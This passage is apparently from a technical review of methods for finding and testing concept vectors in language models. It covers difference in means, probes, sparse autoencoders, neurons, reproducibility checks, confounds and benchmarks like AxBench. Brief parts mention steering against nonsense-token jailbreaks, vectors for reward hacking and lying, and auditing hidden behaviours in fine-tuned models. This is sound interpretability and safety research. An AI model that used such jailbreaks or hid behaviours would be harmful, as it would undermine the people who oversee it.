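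Here E is a table of weights, c and b are lists of constants, and σ is a function that sets most of the numbers in a to zero. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible while keeping only a few of these numbers nonzero at a time. Each dⱼ is a decoder direction, which researchers can use as a concept vector. The SAE that Zhao and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 decoder directions.

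Researchers interpret a decoder direction by looking at the texts that make its number aⱼ large and choosing a name that fits them. The method assumes that activations are sums of a few directions and that the concept has one of its own, but an SAE may spread a concept across several. The encoder computes the numbers in a, so an SAE has separate reading and writing vectors for each concept. SAEs also may not find the units the model works with, and *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) notes that they often do no better than alternatives in causal tests.

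### Why the difference in means and the classifier disagree

Suppose activations have only two numbers. Desperate texts average (2, 1) and neutral texts average (0, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 1). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and they follow a normal distribution. The covariance matrix, which records the variances and how the numbers vary together, is

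Σ = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The best linear classifier multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of this matrix:

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.75) × [1, −0.5; −0.5, 1]

w = (1/0.75) × (1×2 − 0.5×1, −0.5×2 + 1×1) = (1/0.75) × (1.5, 0) = (2, 0).

The classifier gives no weight to the second number, even though it is higher on average in desperate texts. With a correlation of 0.5, a text whose first number is 2 higher should have a second number about 1 higher, whether or not it is desperate. The two groups differ by these same amounts, so the second number adds no information about desperation beyond the first. With equally many texts of each kind, the classifier is right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the difference in means.

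The gap grows with the correlation. At 0.9, the classifier's direction is about (5.8, −4.2), and it is right 91% of the time, compared with 80% for the difference in means. The second weight is negative, even though the second number is higher in desperate texts, because subtracting that number cancels out noise in the first.

However, this only helps if the correlation is the same in the texts where people use the vector. A classifier trained at a correlation of 0.5 is still right 84.1% of the time on texts where the two numbers are uncorrelated, but the difference in means is now right 86.8% of the time. The classifier is therefore better for detection when the researcher has many labelled texts that resemble the ones to be monitored.

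The difference in means is usually the better starting point for steering. Adding (2, 1) moves the average neutral activation to the desperate average, while adding (2, 0) leaves the second number lower than it usually is in desperate texts. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that steering works better with directions closer to the plain difference. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in means steered better than a linear probe for three of six concepts, equally well for two and worse for one. This is weak support, because each concept had only 50 test questions.

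The difference in means is also safer with few texts. For activations of 2,880 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 4.1 million different entries, too many to estimate well from a few hundred stories. With fewer texts than dimensions, a classifier can typically separate the groups perfectly even if the labels are random. The penalty λ limits this problem. As λ grows, the direction of a logistic probe approaches the difference in means, provided the groups have equal numbers of texts.

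High accuracy on held-out texts does not rule out such problems. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic probe on dialogues to detect which of 15 emotions a speaker had, even when the speaker was hiding it. On held-out dialogues, it identified hidden emotions correctly 76% of the time, compared with under 7% for guessing. But its scores on ordinary documents were very low, and the passages that scored highest had little emotional content. The held-out dialogues came from the same prompts as the training dialogues, so they probably shared the quirks the probe learned. This doesn't show that logistic regression caused the failure, because the probe was also trained on different texts from the main emotion vectors.

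### Cleaning up

The emotion recipe removes the main directions of variation in neutral text, enough to account for half of that variation. If these directions are u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the cleaned vector is

v′ = v − (v·u₁)u₁ − (v·u₂)u₂ − …

For example, if the desperation vector is (2, 2, 1) and neutral texts vary mostly along (0, 1, 0), the cleaned vector is (2, 0, 1). This should remove properties that vary a lot among ordinary texts, perhaps formatting or formality. Sofroniew and colleagues say this step reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation in scores, but their main findings also held without it.

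The clean-up can't remove a confound that hardly varies in the neutral transcripts. For example, evictions, deathbeds and unpaid debts may be rare in neutral text but common in stories about desperation. The clean-up could also remove part of the concept. If the neutral transcripts vary in friendliness, the vector for "loving" may lose whatever it shares with friendliness.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors were generally most active in the parts of the training stories where a character expresses an emotion or the reader can infer one. They take this as evidence that the vectors mainly represent emotion. The finding makes it unlikely that a vector mostly measures something that runs evenly through a story, such as its style. But bad news often comes in the same sentence as the desperation it causes, so a vector that partly measured bad news could pass the same check.

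Zhao and colleagues use an SAE to clean up the activations before calculating the vector. They run the positive and negative examples through the SAE, keep the k decoder directions whose activity differs most between the two groups, set the others to zero, and rebuild the activations. They report that the best cleaned version of the difference in means steered Llama-3.1-8B better than the original for five of six concepts. However, that comparison uses the best of four values of k for each concept, judged on only 50 questions. With k fixed at 1,000, the cleaned difference in means still did better for five concepts, by two to eight percentage points, but the cleaned linear probe did worse than the original probe for five. Researchers should therefore report results with and without clean-up.

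### Using the model's own neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that it may be unnecessary to construct directions, because a model's individual neurons are already interpretable. A neuron is one unit inside a feed-forward part of a layer. It computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result back. Each neuron therefore has a writing vector that the model uses and that researchers can find without training anything. The objection that one could rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour doesn't apply to neurons. Each neuron puts its own number through a non-linear function, so rotating those numbers would change the result.

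Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because many of them respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. SAEs were an attempt to separate those concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data. He presents this as a working hypothesis about networks in general.

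His colleagues at the company Goodfire tested the idea on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's "experts", blocks of neurons that the model selects separately for each token, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than any other. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy. But the comparison was with random text, which made the test easy. The description "geography" might do well even if the neuron responded only to Colorado.

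Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. This removes one of the main reasons for training an SAE.

The sparsity is less impressive in absolute numbers. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in prediction error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested needed 7.8% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, but about 18% when the count included an expert that runs on every token. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain everything a model does with a token,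 though it matters less to someone who needs only a few neurons for one concept.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of the Anthropic Fellows Program tested whether neurons are useful for interpretability. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

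In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and the Jacobian lens, which links a neuron's output to words in the vocabulary. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

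There is also evidence against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components of the activations gave more complete and easier to understand explanations than neurons did. This doesn't refute Cammarata, who blames the architecture of early networks for their confusing neurons, but it does show that neurons aren't always the best basis. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* offers a compromise between neurons and learned directions. It builds each direction from a small group of neurons, so that the direction stays tied to the model's own parts.

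The main objection to learned directions is that a probe or an SAE is a second model with its own errors, and a researcher may end up studying those errors instead of the language model. Using neurons avoids that problem, but someone still has to look at texts and outputs to decide that a neuron stands for desperation, and the concept may be spread over many neurons or mixed into ones with broader roles. A trained detector is still usually the better choice when a researcher has good labelled examples. Otherwise, it makes sense to search the neurons first, since this requires no labels or training.

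## Checking that the vector is reproducible

A recipe always returns a vector, but another researcher who follows it with different texts may get a different one. If so, conclusions about the direction of the first vector, such as which other concept vectors it resembles, may reflect only the choice of texts. Researchers can check this without collecting new data.

### Split-half agreement

The usual check works like this:

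1. Divide the texts at random into two halves.
2. Build a vector from each half with the same recipe.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two vectors.
4. Repeat with new random divisions and average the results.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, call the average split-half agreement and use 100 divisions.

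If two estimates of a concept vector have a cosine of 0.2, they agree far more than chance would predict, since random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. But vectors for different concepts often agree more than chance too, so this is only weak evidence that the vector is reproducible.

Texts that share something besides the concept should stay in the same half. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues' recipe produces 12 desperation stories on each topic. If one topic is a lost dog and six of its stories go into each half, both vectors will contain whatever the model associates with lost dogs. The two vectors will then agree more than either would with a vector made from new topics.

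*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) measured a similar effect in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli built emotion vectors from recordings of ten speakers. When the vectors for two different emotions came from different speakers, roughly a third of their apparent similarity disappeared.

When the vectors came from separate speakers, the anger vector had a cosine of 0.65 with a second anger vector and 0.60 with a surprise vector. Anger and surprise were therefore nearly as similar as two vectors for the same emotion. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) also uses split-half agreement as a reference, dividing the data by patient. The overlap between emotions also affected the model's output. When Kuli added the anger vector to Moshi's activations, a classifier rated the speech as more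 happy than angry.

### How many texts are enough

Suppose each pair of texts, one with the concept and one without, gives the difference s + e, where s is the same for every pair and e is random noise. Averaging n pairs leaves s unchanged and divides the average squared length of the noise, E, by n. In a high-dimensional space, the noise in one half is nearly perpendicular to s and to the noise in the other half, so the agreement between two vectors built from n pairs each is about

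r = |s|² / (|s|² + E/n) = n / (n + k), where k = E/|s|².

Agreement reaches 0.5 when n equals k, and 0.9 when n is nine times k.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that when a vector is computed from a fixed set of concept examples and N random ones, its variance falls roughly as 1/N for large N. This holds for both logistic regression and the difference in means. However, because the concept examples are fixed, adding random images can't make up for an unrepresentative set of 50 pictures of stripes.

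### A test on 1,036 concepts

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) tested reproducibility on 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety in *From Stories to Features*. They defined each concept together with an opposite, because a concept's direction can depend on what it is contrasted with. For example, they paired "genuine goal pursuit", in which an agent works towards the intended objective, with "reward hacking", in which an agent finds ways to get credit without achieving it.

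Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V4-flash, invent situations and write two stories about each, one for the concept and one for its opposite. Ten situations for every combination of five languages, ten genres and the two models gave 1,000 stories for each concept and 1,000 for its opposite. In total, about 2 million stories cost roughly $500. The researchers then calculated the difference in means, skipping the first 50 tokens of each story, in six models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each with and without training to follow instructions.

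Vectors built from only 8 stories per side separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that a random story with the concept scores above a random story without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But two vectors for the same concept, built from different sets of 8 stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, AUROC rose to 0.985–0.997 and the cosine to 0.91–0.93. Vectors built from two halves of the full set, each with 500 stories per side, had a cosine of 0.994–0.995.

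The formula fits these results well. The agreement at 8 stories implies that k is between 9 and 12.5, which predicts 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories. At 500 stories the formula predicts only about 0.98. The actual figure is probably higher because that comparison kept the two stories about each situation in the same half, so the situation's effects cancelled out. The smaller samples, by contrast, drew the two sides independently.

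A vector can be far from the best direction and still separate texts. Suppose two vectors each have a cosine of 0.66 with the best direction, the one that an unlimited number of stories would give, and their errors are unrelated. Their cosine with each other is then about 0.44 (0.66²). But the errors mostly point in directions in which the two groups of stories don't differ, so they only add some noise to the scores. If the group averages are four standard deviations apart along the best direction, and activations vary equally in all directions, using one of these vectors lowers AUROC from 0.998 to 0.97.

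Good classification therefore does not show that a direction is stable, and neither does good steering. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors built from different types of prompt for the same behaviour pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well. This matters a lot for claims about the direction itself, such as that a model represents desperation as similar to fear, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to sort texts or change a model's output.

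Some concepts also need more stories than others. Truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% to converge in every model. This is a problem for safety researchers, who care more about lying than about most concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues found that convergence was generally slower when the two sides used similar words. A pilot with 8 stories per side gives a good idea of which concepts will converge slowly.

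Even high agreement between two vectors for the same concept needs to be compared with the similarity between vectors for related concepts. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference. This is higher than the typical agreement between two vectors for the same concept at 128 stories. With the full set of stories, sampling noise was small enough that every concept could be distinguished from its nearest neighbour.

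### Changing the format, language and author

Comparing random halves of one collection shows only how much the vector depends on which stories were chosen. Scherbakov and colleagues also varied how they presented the stories to the model, for example as plain text, as a user's message or as the assistant's reply. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.918 to 0.972. A cosine of 0.918 is an angle of about 23 degrees, compared with 6 degrees between the two halves of the full set, though they describe the vectors as almost identical. Vectors for verbosity and for mentioning one's training changed the most, while vectors for emotional and moral concepts, such as comforting versus tormenting, hardly changed.

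They then left out one language, genre or author model at a time, built vectors from the remaining stories, and tested them on the omitted stories. Median AUROC was at least 0.993 in every case. The cosine similarity between these vectors and ones built from the omitted stories was about 0.95 for languages and 0.92 for genres, but only 0.87 for author models. A researcher who used stories from only one author model would probably have found near-perfect split-half agreement and missed that the other model's stories gave a somewhat different direction.

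### Natural text and steering

To test the vectors on natural text, Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 web passages. They took the 128 highest-scoring texts for each side of each concept and used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge whether the highlighted words expressed that side of the concept. Every concept pair had at least one confirmed example in each of the three model families, and at least 1,025 pairs had 16 or more. The judge model confirmed about half of the candidates. This shows that the vectors can find real examples, but the test doesn't measure how many they miss.

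They steered the models by adding each vector or its opposite while the models answered neutral prompts. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, staying on topic and fluency. They combined these into one score, which is zero if any of the three is zero. At the best layer and strength for each model, the average combined score was 1.18 to 1.27. Strong steering sometimes made the answers highly repetitive. When the added vector was half as long as a typical activation, this happened in 47% of Qwen3-8B's answers steered towards the opposite of a concept, compared with 2% of Gemma's.

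Steering also weakened jailbreaks that add a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to a harmful request. Steering Qwen3-8B with five safety-related vectors reduced the average harmfulness of its answers from 0.527 to 0.079 on a scale of 0 to 1. Random vectors of the same length reduced it to 0.377, so most of the effect depended on the direction. The safety vectors made little difference in Gemma, where the attack rarely worked even without steering.

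### Sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba

The stories above are plentiful and mostly in languages the models know well. Said and colleagues studied a harder case, with 100 pairs of short messages in each of English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language, native speakers wrote four pairs on each of 25 topics, and each pair had one pleased message and one annoyed message.

They used ten topics to choose a layer in each of four models (three versions of Gemma 4, plus AfroLlama). They measured split-half agreement on the other 15 topics, with no topic appearing in both halves. They also trained a logistic probe on the first ten topics and tested it on the other 15. The table shows the range of results across the models, using activations from the last token of each message.

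| Language | Split-half agreement | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74–0.87 | 97–100% |
| Hausa | 0.59–0.76 | 77–87% |
| Yoruba | 0.10–0.40 | 62–74% |

The languages ranked in the same order in all 77 possible comparisons across models and ways of dividing the topics, although these comparisons reuse the same messages. In the smallest Gemma model, the agreement for Yoruba was 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero, but the probe still did better than guessing.

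The direction given by the probe's weights was even less stable. When Said and colleagues trained probes on separate halves of the data, the difference in means agreed better between halves than the probe weights did in all 23 combinations of model, language and method that they could compare. For English in the smallest Gemma model, the agreement was 0.86 for the difference in means and 0.52 for the probe weights. They had chosen the layers to suit the difference in means, which may explain part of the gap.

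The study doesn't show why Yoruba does worse. The models split Yoruba into more tokens per word, 2.6 to 2.9 compared with 1.1 for English, but they have probably also seen much less Yoruba text. Using more pairs might help. By the formula above, the best Yoruba result, 0.40 with about 30 pairs in each half, would rise to 0.9 with roughly 400 pairs in each half. The added pairs would have to cover new topics, since pairs on the same topic share some of their noise.

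### Replacing the vector with a distribution

Another response to unstable vectors is to keep many of them. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose representing a concept by a Gaussian distribution over vectors, called a Gaussian concept subspace. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird", GPT-4o wrote 5,000 descriptions that fit the concept and 5,000 that didn't. The researchers drew 1,000 of each at random, trained a logistic probe on them, and repeated this to get 1,000 probe vectors. The average of these vectors is the centre of the distribution, and the variance of each coordinate gives its width. They then sampled new vectors within one standard deviation of the centre.

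The original vectors had cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9 with one another, while the sampled vectors had cosines above 0.93 and usually classified texts at least as well. The higher cosines are expected because the sampled vectors are close to the centre by design. When used to make movie reviews more joyful, the average of the sampled vectors scored 2.98 for joyfulness, compared with 3.02 for a single probe trained on all the data. The average produced more fluent text at those settings, but this comparison mostly tests the benefit of averaging rather than of having a distribution.

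The width of the distribution also probably reveals little about the concept. If the variance falls as 1/N, training each probe on four times as many texts would roughly halve the width, even though the model would be the same. The distribution is more useful for putting error bars on a readout. A researcher could calculate the readout with each of the 1,000 vectors and see how much it changes.

### Confounds that reproduce perfectly

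Split-half agreement cannot reveal a confound that is present in all the texts, because the confound enters both halves. The confound can even increase agreement, since s in the formula includes everything that consistently differs between the two groups. If a confound contributes as much to s as the concept does, at a right angle to it, |s|² doubles and k halves. An agreement of 0.50 then rises to 0.67, although half of |s|² comes from the confound.

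Said and colleagues found an extreme example in AfroLlama. When they averaged activations over all tokens of the Yoruba messages, the highest agreement at any layer was 0.943. But the cosine between that layer's sentiment vector and a vector for sentence length was 0.997 in absolute value, so the vector was reliable but not a valid measure of sentiment. They therefore required this absolute cosine to be below 0.15 when choosing layers. This guards against confounding by length, but not by unknown factors.

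Wording is a possible confound in the 1,036-concept study. The two stories in each pair share a situation, but "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. A classifier that used only words and two-word phrases distinguished the two kinds of story with a median AUROC of 0.986. Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten concept pairs with generic nouns such as "thing" and rebuilt the vectors. Eight still had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original, but one fell to 0.78. Most of the ten vectors therefore depend little on the replaced words, though they could still reflect broader differences in wording.

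The study also relied on language models at almost every stage. They helped draft the definitions and wrote all the stories, and gpt-oss-120b wrote the steering prompts and judged both the natural examples and the steered answers. If these models share a stereotype, such as that liars are nervous, the stories in both halves could reflect it, and so could the judge's ratings. More stories from the same models wouldn't reveal the problem, so checking for it requires texts or ratings from people.

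## Testing whether the vector detects the concept

A detection test is more informative when its texts share little with the original texts except the concept, because the test can't reveal a confound that both sets share. The table lists four kinds of test for a desperation vector, from easiest to hardest, each with an example of a flawed vector that could still pass.

| Test texts | A flawed vector that could still pass |
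|---|---|
| New stories from the same recipe | One that measures anything the desperation stories share, such as bad news or stock phrases |
| Natural text, such as web pages and chats | One that detects the word "desperate" and its synonyms |
| Texts that imply desperation without naming it | One that detects topics such as debt and eviction |
| Near-identical texts in which only the meaning changes | One that measures something that changes along with desperation, such as danger |

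### Testing the emotion vectors

New texts from the same source as the training texts are a weak test. The logistic probe that Sofroniew and colleagues trained on dialogues did well on new dialogues but gave very low scores to ordinary documents.

They tested their main emotion vectors on natural text from two large document collections, Common Corpus and parts of The Pile, and two collections of chatbot conversations. The passages that scored highest on each vector illustrated the right emotion, so the vectors don't only work on stories written by Claude.

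The highest-scoring passages don't show what a vector misses. Suppose 1,000 passages in a collection express desperation, and the 20 highest-scoring passages are all among them. The vector would look perfect even if the other 980 scored no higher than average.

For the third kind of test, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve user messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it. In the message for "sad", the user's dog has died after fourteen years. In the one for "afraid", someone is breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the activation at the colon just before Claude's reply. The messages generally scored high on the vector for the intended emotion, so the vectors don't just detect emotion words. But with only one message per emotion, the test can't distinguish a vector for sadness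 from one for death or pets.

All twelve messages also activated the "loving" vector, even the one about a coworker who stole credit for the user's work. Sofroniew and colleagues think this reflects Claude's tendency to reply with empathy. This is plausible because scores at this colon closely track the emotion of the reply. For the same reason, a high score here doesn't necessarily measure what the user feels.

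The hardest test is to change only a number in the text. In one template, a user says they have taken a certain amount of Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers varied the dose from safe to dangerous. The emotion scores changed with the dose. The topic, style and the rest of the wording stayed the same, so they can't explain the change. A vector that responds to large numbers could still pass, so it helps to include templates in which a larger number is good news, such as the number of months of rent someone has saved.

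This is the best evidence of the four that the vectors respond to meaning, but it doesn't show which part of the meaning they respond to. A dangerous dose makes the situation more frightening and urgent and makes the model more likely to write a warning, so a vector for fear, urgency or an upcoming warning would pass the test.

Researchers can also change something other than the concept, and the score should then stay the same. Klein's readouts for restaurant service failed this test, because their scores moved when only the opinion of the food changed.

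### Control tasks

A good score can also come from the probe rather than the model. A flexible enough probe with enough training data can memorize the right answer for each word, even if the activations reveal nothing except which word it is. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict those labels. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this second task, so the probe has to memorize the labels. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

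| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real labels. But the largest can learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to tell which word the model is processing.

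*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control tasks themselves have a problem. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, only 19.8 points lower than on the real ones, even though it had appeared the most selective in other tests. Control tasks assume that activations contain no information about the random labels, but activations do contain information about which word the model is processing, and the word determines its label. Low selectivity may therefore partly reflect the model rather than the probe.

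High selectivity is also easy to overinterpret, because it guards against memorization but not confounds. Random labels are unrelated to the confounds, so a desperation probe that measured only bad news would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, making it highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* nevertheless takes high selectivity to indicate that the model genuinely encodes the property.

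Control tasks are more useful when the random labels follow a shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help the model solve a problem when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which preserved the relationship between labels and position but removed any other relationship between labels and activations. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

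A researcher could apply the same idea to the emotion stories by labeling each of the 100 topics "desperate" or "neutral" at random and building a vector from half of the stories on each topic. If the vector predicts the random labels of the other stories, it is picking up topics, so the real test should use topics that weren't used to build the vector.

### Word counts

The simplest baseline is a classifier trained only on the word counts of each text, without the language model. If it does about as well as the concept vector, the vector's score is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary. Scherbakov and colleagues' word-based classifier separated their stories about as well as their vectors did, so the vectors' scores on those stories are unremarkable, and the tests on natural text matter more. The Tylenol template doesn't need this baseline because its words hardly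 change from one version to the next.

### Random networks

Another control is to apply the same method to a network with random weights, which can't have learned any concepts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They deliberately didn't correct for the number of places they had looked, so standard analyses found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

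The paper proposes comparing a probe's score on the real network with its scores on B random versions of the network. If r of these versions score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1).

Twenty random versions are enough to reach p < 0.05, because p is 1/21 ≈ 0.048 if none of them matches the real network.

The researchers first tried this on probes that use activations from the language model BERT to predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish the result at any layer from those of 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random versions.

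Probes on random networks do well because these networks still give each word its own activation. The average activation over a sentence therefore retains a lot of information about which words the sentence contains, and the probe works a bit like a word-count classifier. If a probe scores no better on the trained network than on a random one, its score is no evidence that training put the concept there, though the trained network may still represent the concept.

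Some findings hold up in this comparison. The researchers also used Pythia-160M's representations of place names to predict latitude and longitude, this time randomizing the layers but keeping the learned word embeddings, the lists of numbers the model looks up for each token. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and by its final layers the trained model explained clearly more than 38%.

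In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. A language model then described what each SAE feature responds to, and they tested whether the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

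Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "small", while the trained models also had features for more abstract ideas, especially in later layers. A feature for the word "small" is easy to describe accurately, so it gets a high score. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found anything the model learned, not that SAEs fail on trained models.

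### Random directions

Comparing a vector with random directions is easy to do, but it is a weak test. Suppose two groups of texts differ by four standard deviations along the best direction, and activations have 2,880 dimensions and vary equally in all directions. A typical random direction has a cosine of about 0.02 with the best one, which gives an AUROC of about 0.52. Almost any vector built from labelled texts will score higher.

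Random directions are more useful for judging a vector that someone picked from a large set. With 50 texts in each group, the AUROC of a useless direction typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.06. Zhao and colleagues used an SAE with 131,072 features, and the best of that many independent useless directions would reach about 0.75 by chance. A researcher who searches an SAE for the best "desperation" feature therefore needs to test it on new texts.

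### AxBench

Few studies test many methods on the same concepts. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did so for 500 concepts, at two layers each in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features. For each concept, the dataset had responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include it and other responses without it. Each method that needed training data got 144 labelled examples per concept.

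The detection test measured AUROC on about 72 new examples per concept. Some were hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

To test steering, the researchers had the model answer ten ordinary instructions per concept while they tried to make it include the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives zero. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

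| Method | Detection (0.5–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
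| Fine-tuning, three methods | – | 0.615–0.741 |

For detection, prompting means asking a language model whether the text contains the concept. For steering, it means putting an instruction to include the concept before the user's request. One of the three fine-tuning methods retrains the whole model, and it was tested only on Gemma-2-2B and 20 concepts.

The difference in means detected concepts as well as any other method, despite its simplicity. But word counts scored within 0.03 of it, so many of the concepts must be easy to recognize from vocabulary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels they started from tend to describe particular tokens rather than abstract ideas. The results are therefore weaker evidence about how well these methods detect a concept like deception. The methods also did worse when only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, as is common in monitoring.

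The linear probe and the difference in means were statistically tied at detection, but the probe's steering score was less than half as high. This fits the earlier evidence that the vector that best detects a concept is often not the one that best steers the model. ReFT-r1 did well at both detection and steering because it was trained to do both.

### Later results on AxBench

In the original study, steering with SAE features or linear probes may have been no better than not steering at all. SAE features scored 0.165 and linear probes 0.098. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) later tested three models without steering on 50 AxBench concepts, and they scored 0.159 to 0.169, presumably because some answers include the concept anyway. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of models and concepts.

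The paper also tested whether the ranking of methods changes if steered answers have to meet a minimum for fluency and following instructions. The ranking stayed the same at every minimum where a comparison was possible. But when the minimum was above 1.2 out of 2, scores fell sharply, mostly for the methods that steered most strongly.

The result for prompting has held up. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reported 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B with prompts averaging 93 tokens, close to the original study's 1.07. Scores for fine-tuning depend much more on the setup. LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights, originally scored 0.64 on Gemma-2-2B. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a version of LoRA scored 0.914 on the same model, and a lightweight alternative called a shift adapter scored 0.867. Both are higher than the 0.70–0.73 that Wu and colleagues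 reported for prompting that model. A method's low score on AxBench may therefore partly reflect poor tuning.

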